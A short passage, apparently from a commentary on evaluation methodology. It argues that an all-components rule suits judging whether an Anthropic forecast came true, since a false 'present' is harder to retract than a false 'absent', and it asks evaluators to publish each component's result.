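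The whole package is still worth testing, since people also want to know whether Anthropic's forecast came true. For that purpose, a false "present" is probably worse than a false "absent". The next test can correct a false "absent" a few months later, but a company that has celebrated an arrival has little reason to take it back. The all-components rule is therefore a good choice for judging the forecast, provided that evaluators publish each component's result as soon as they confirm it and never report "undecided" as "absent".
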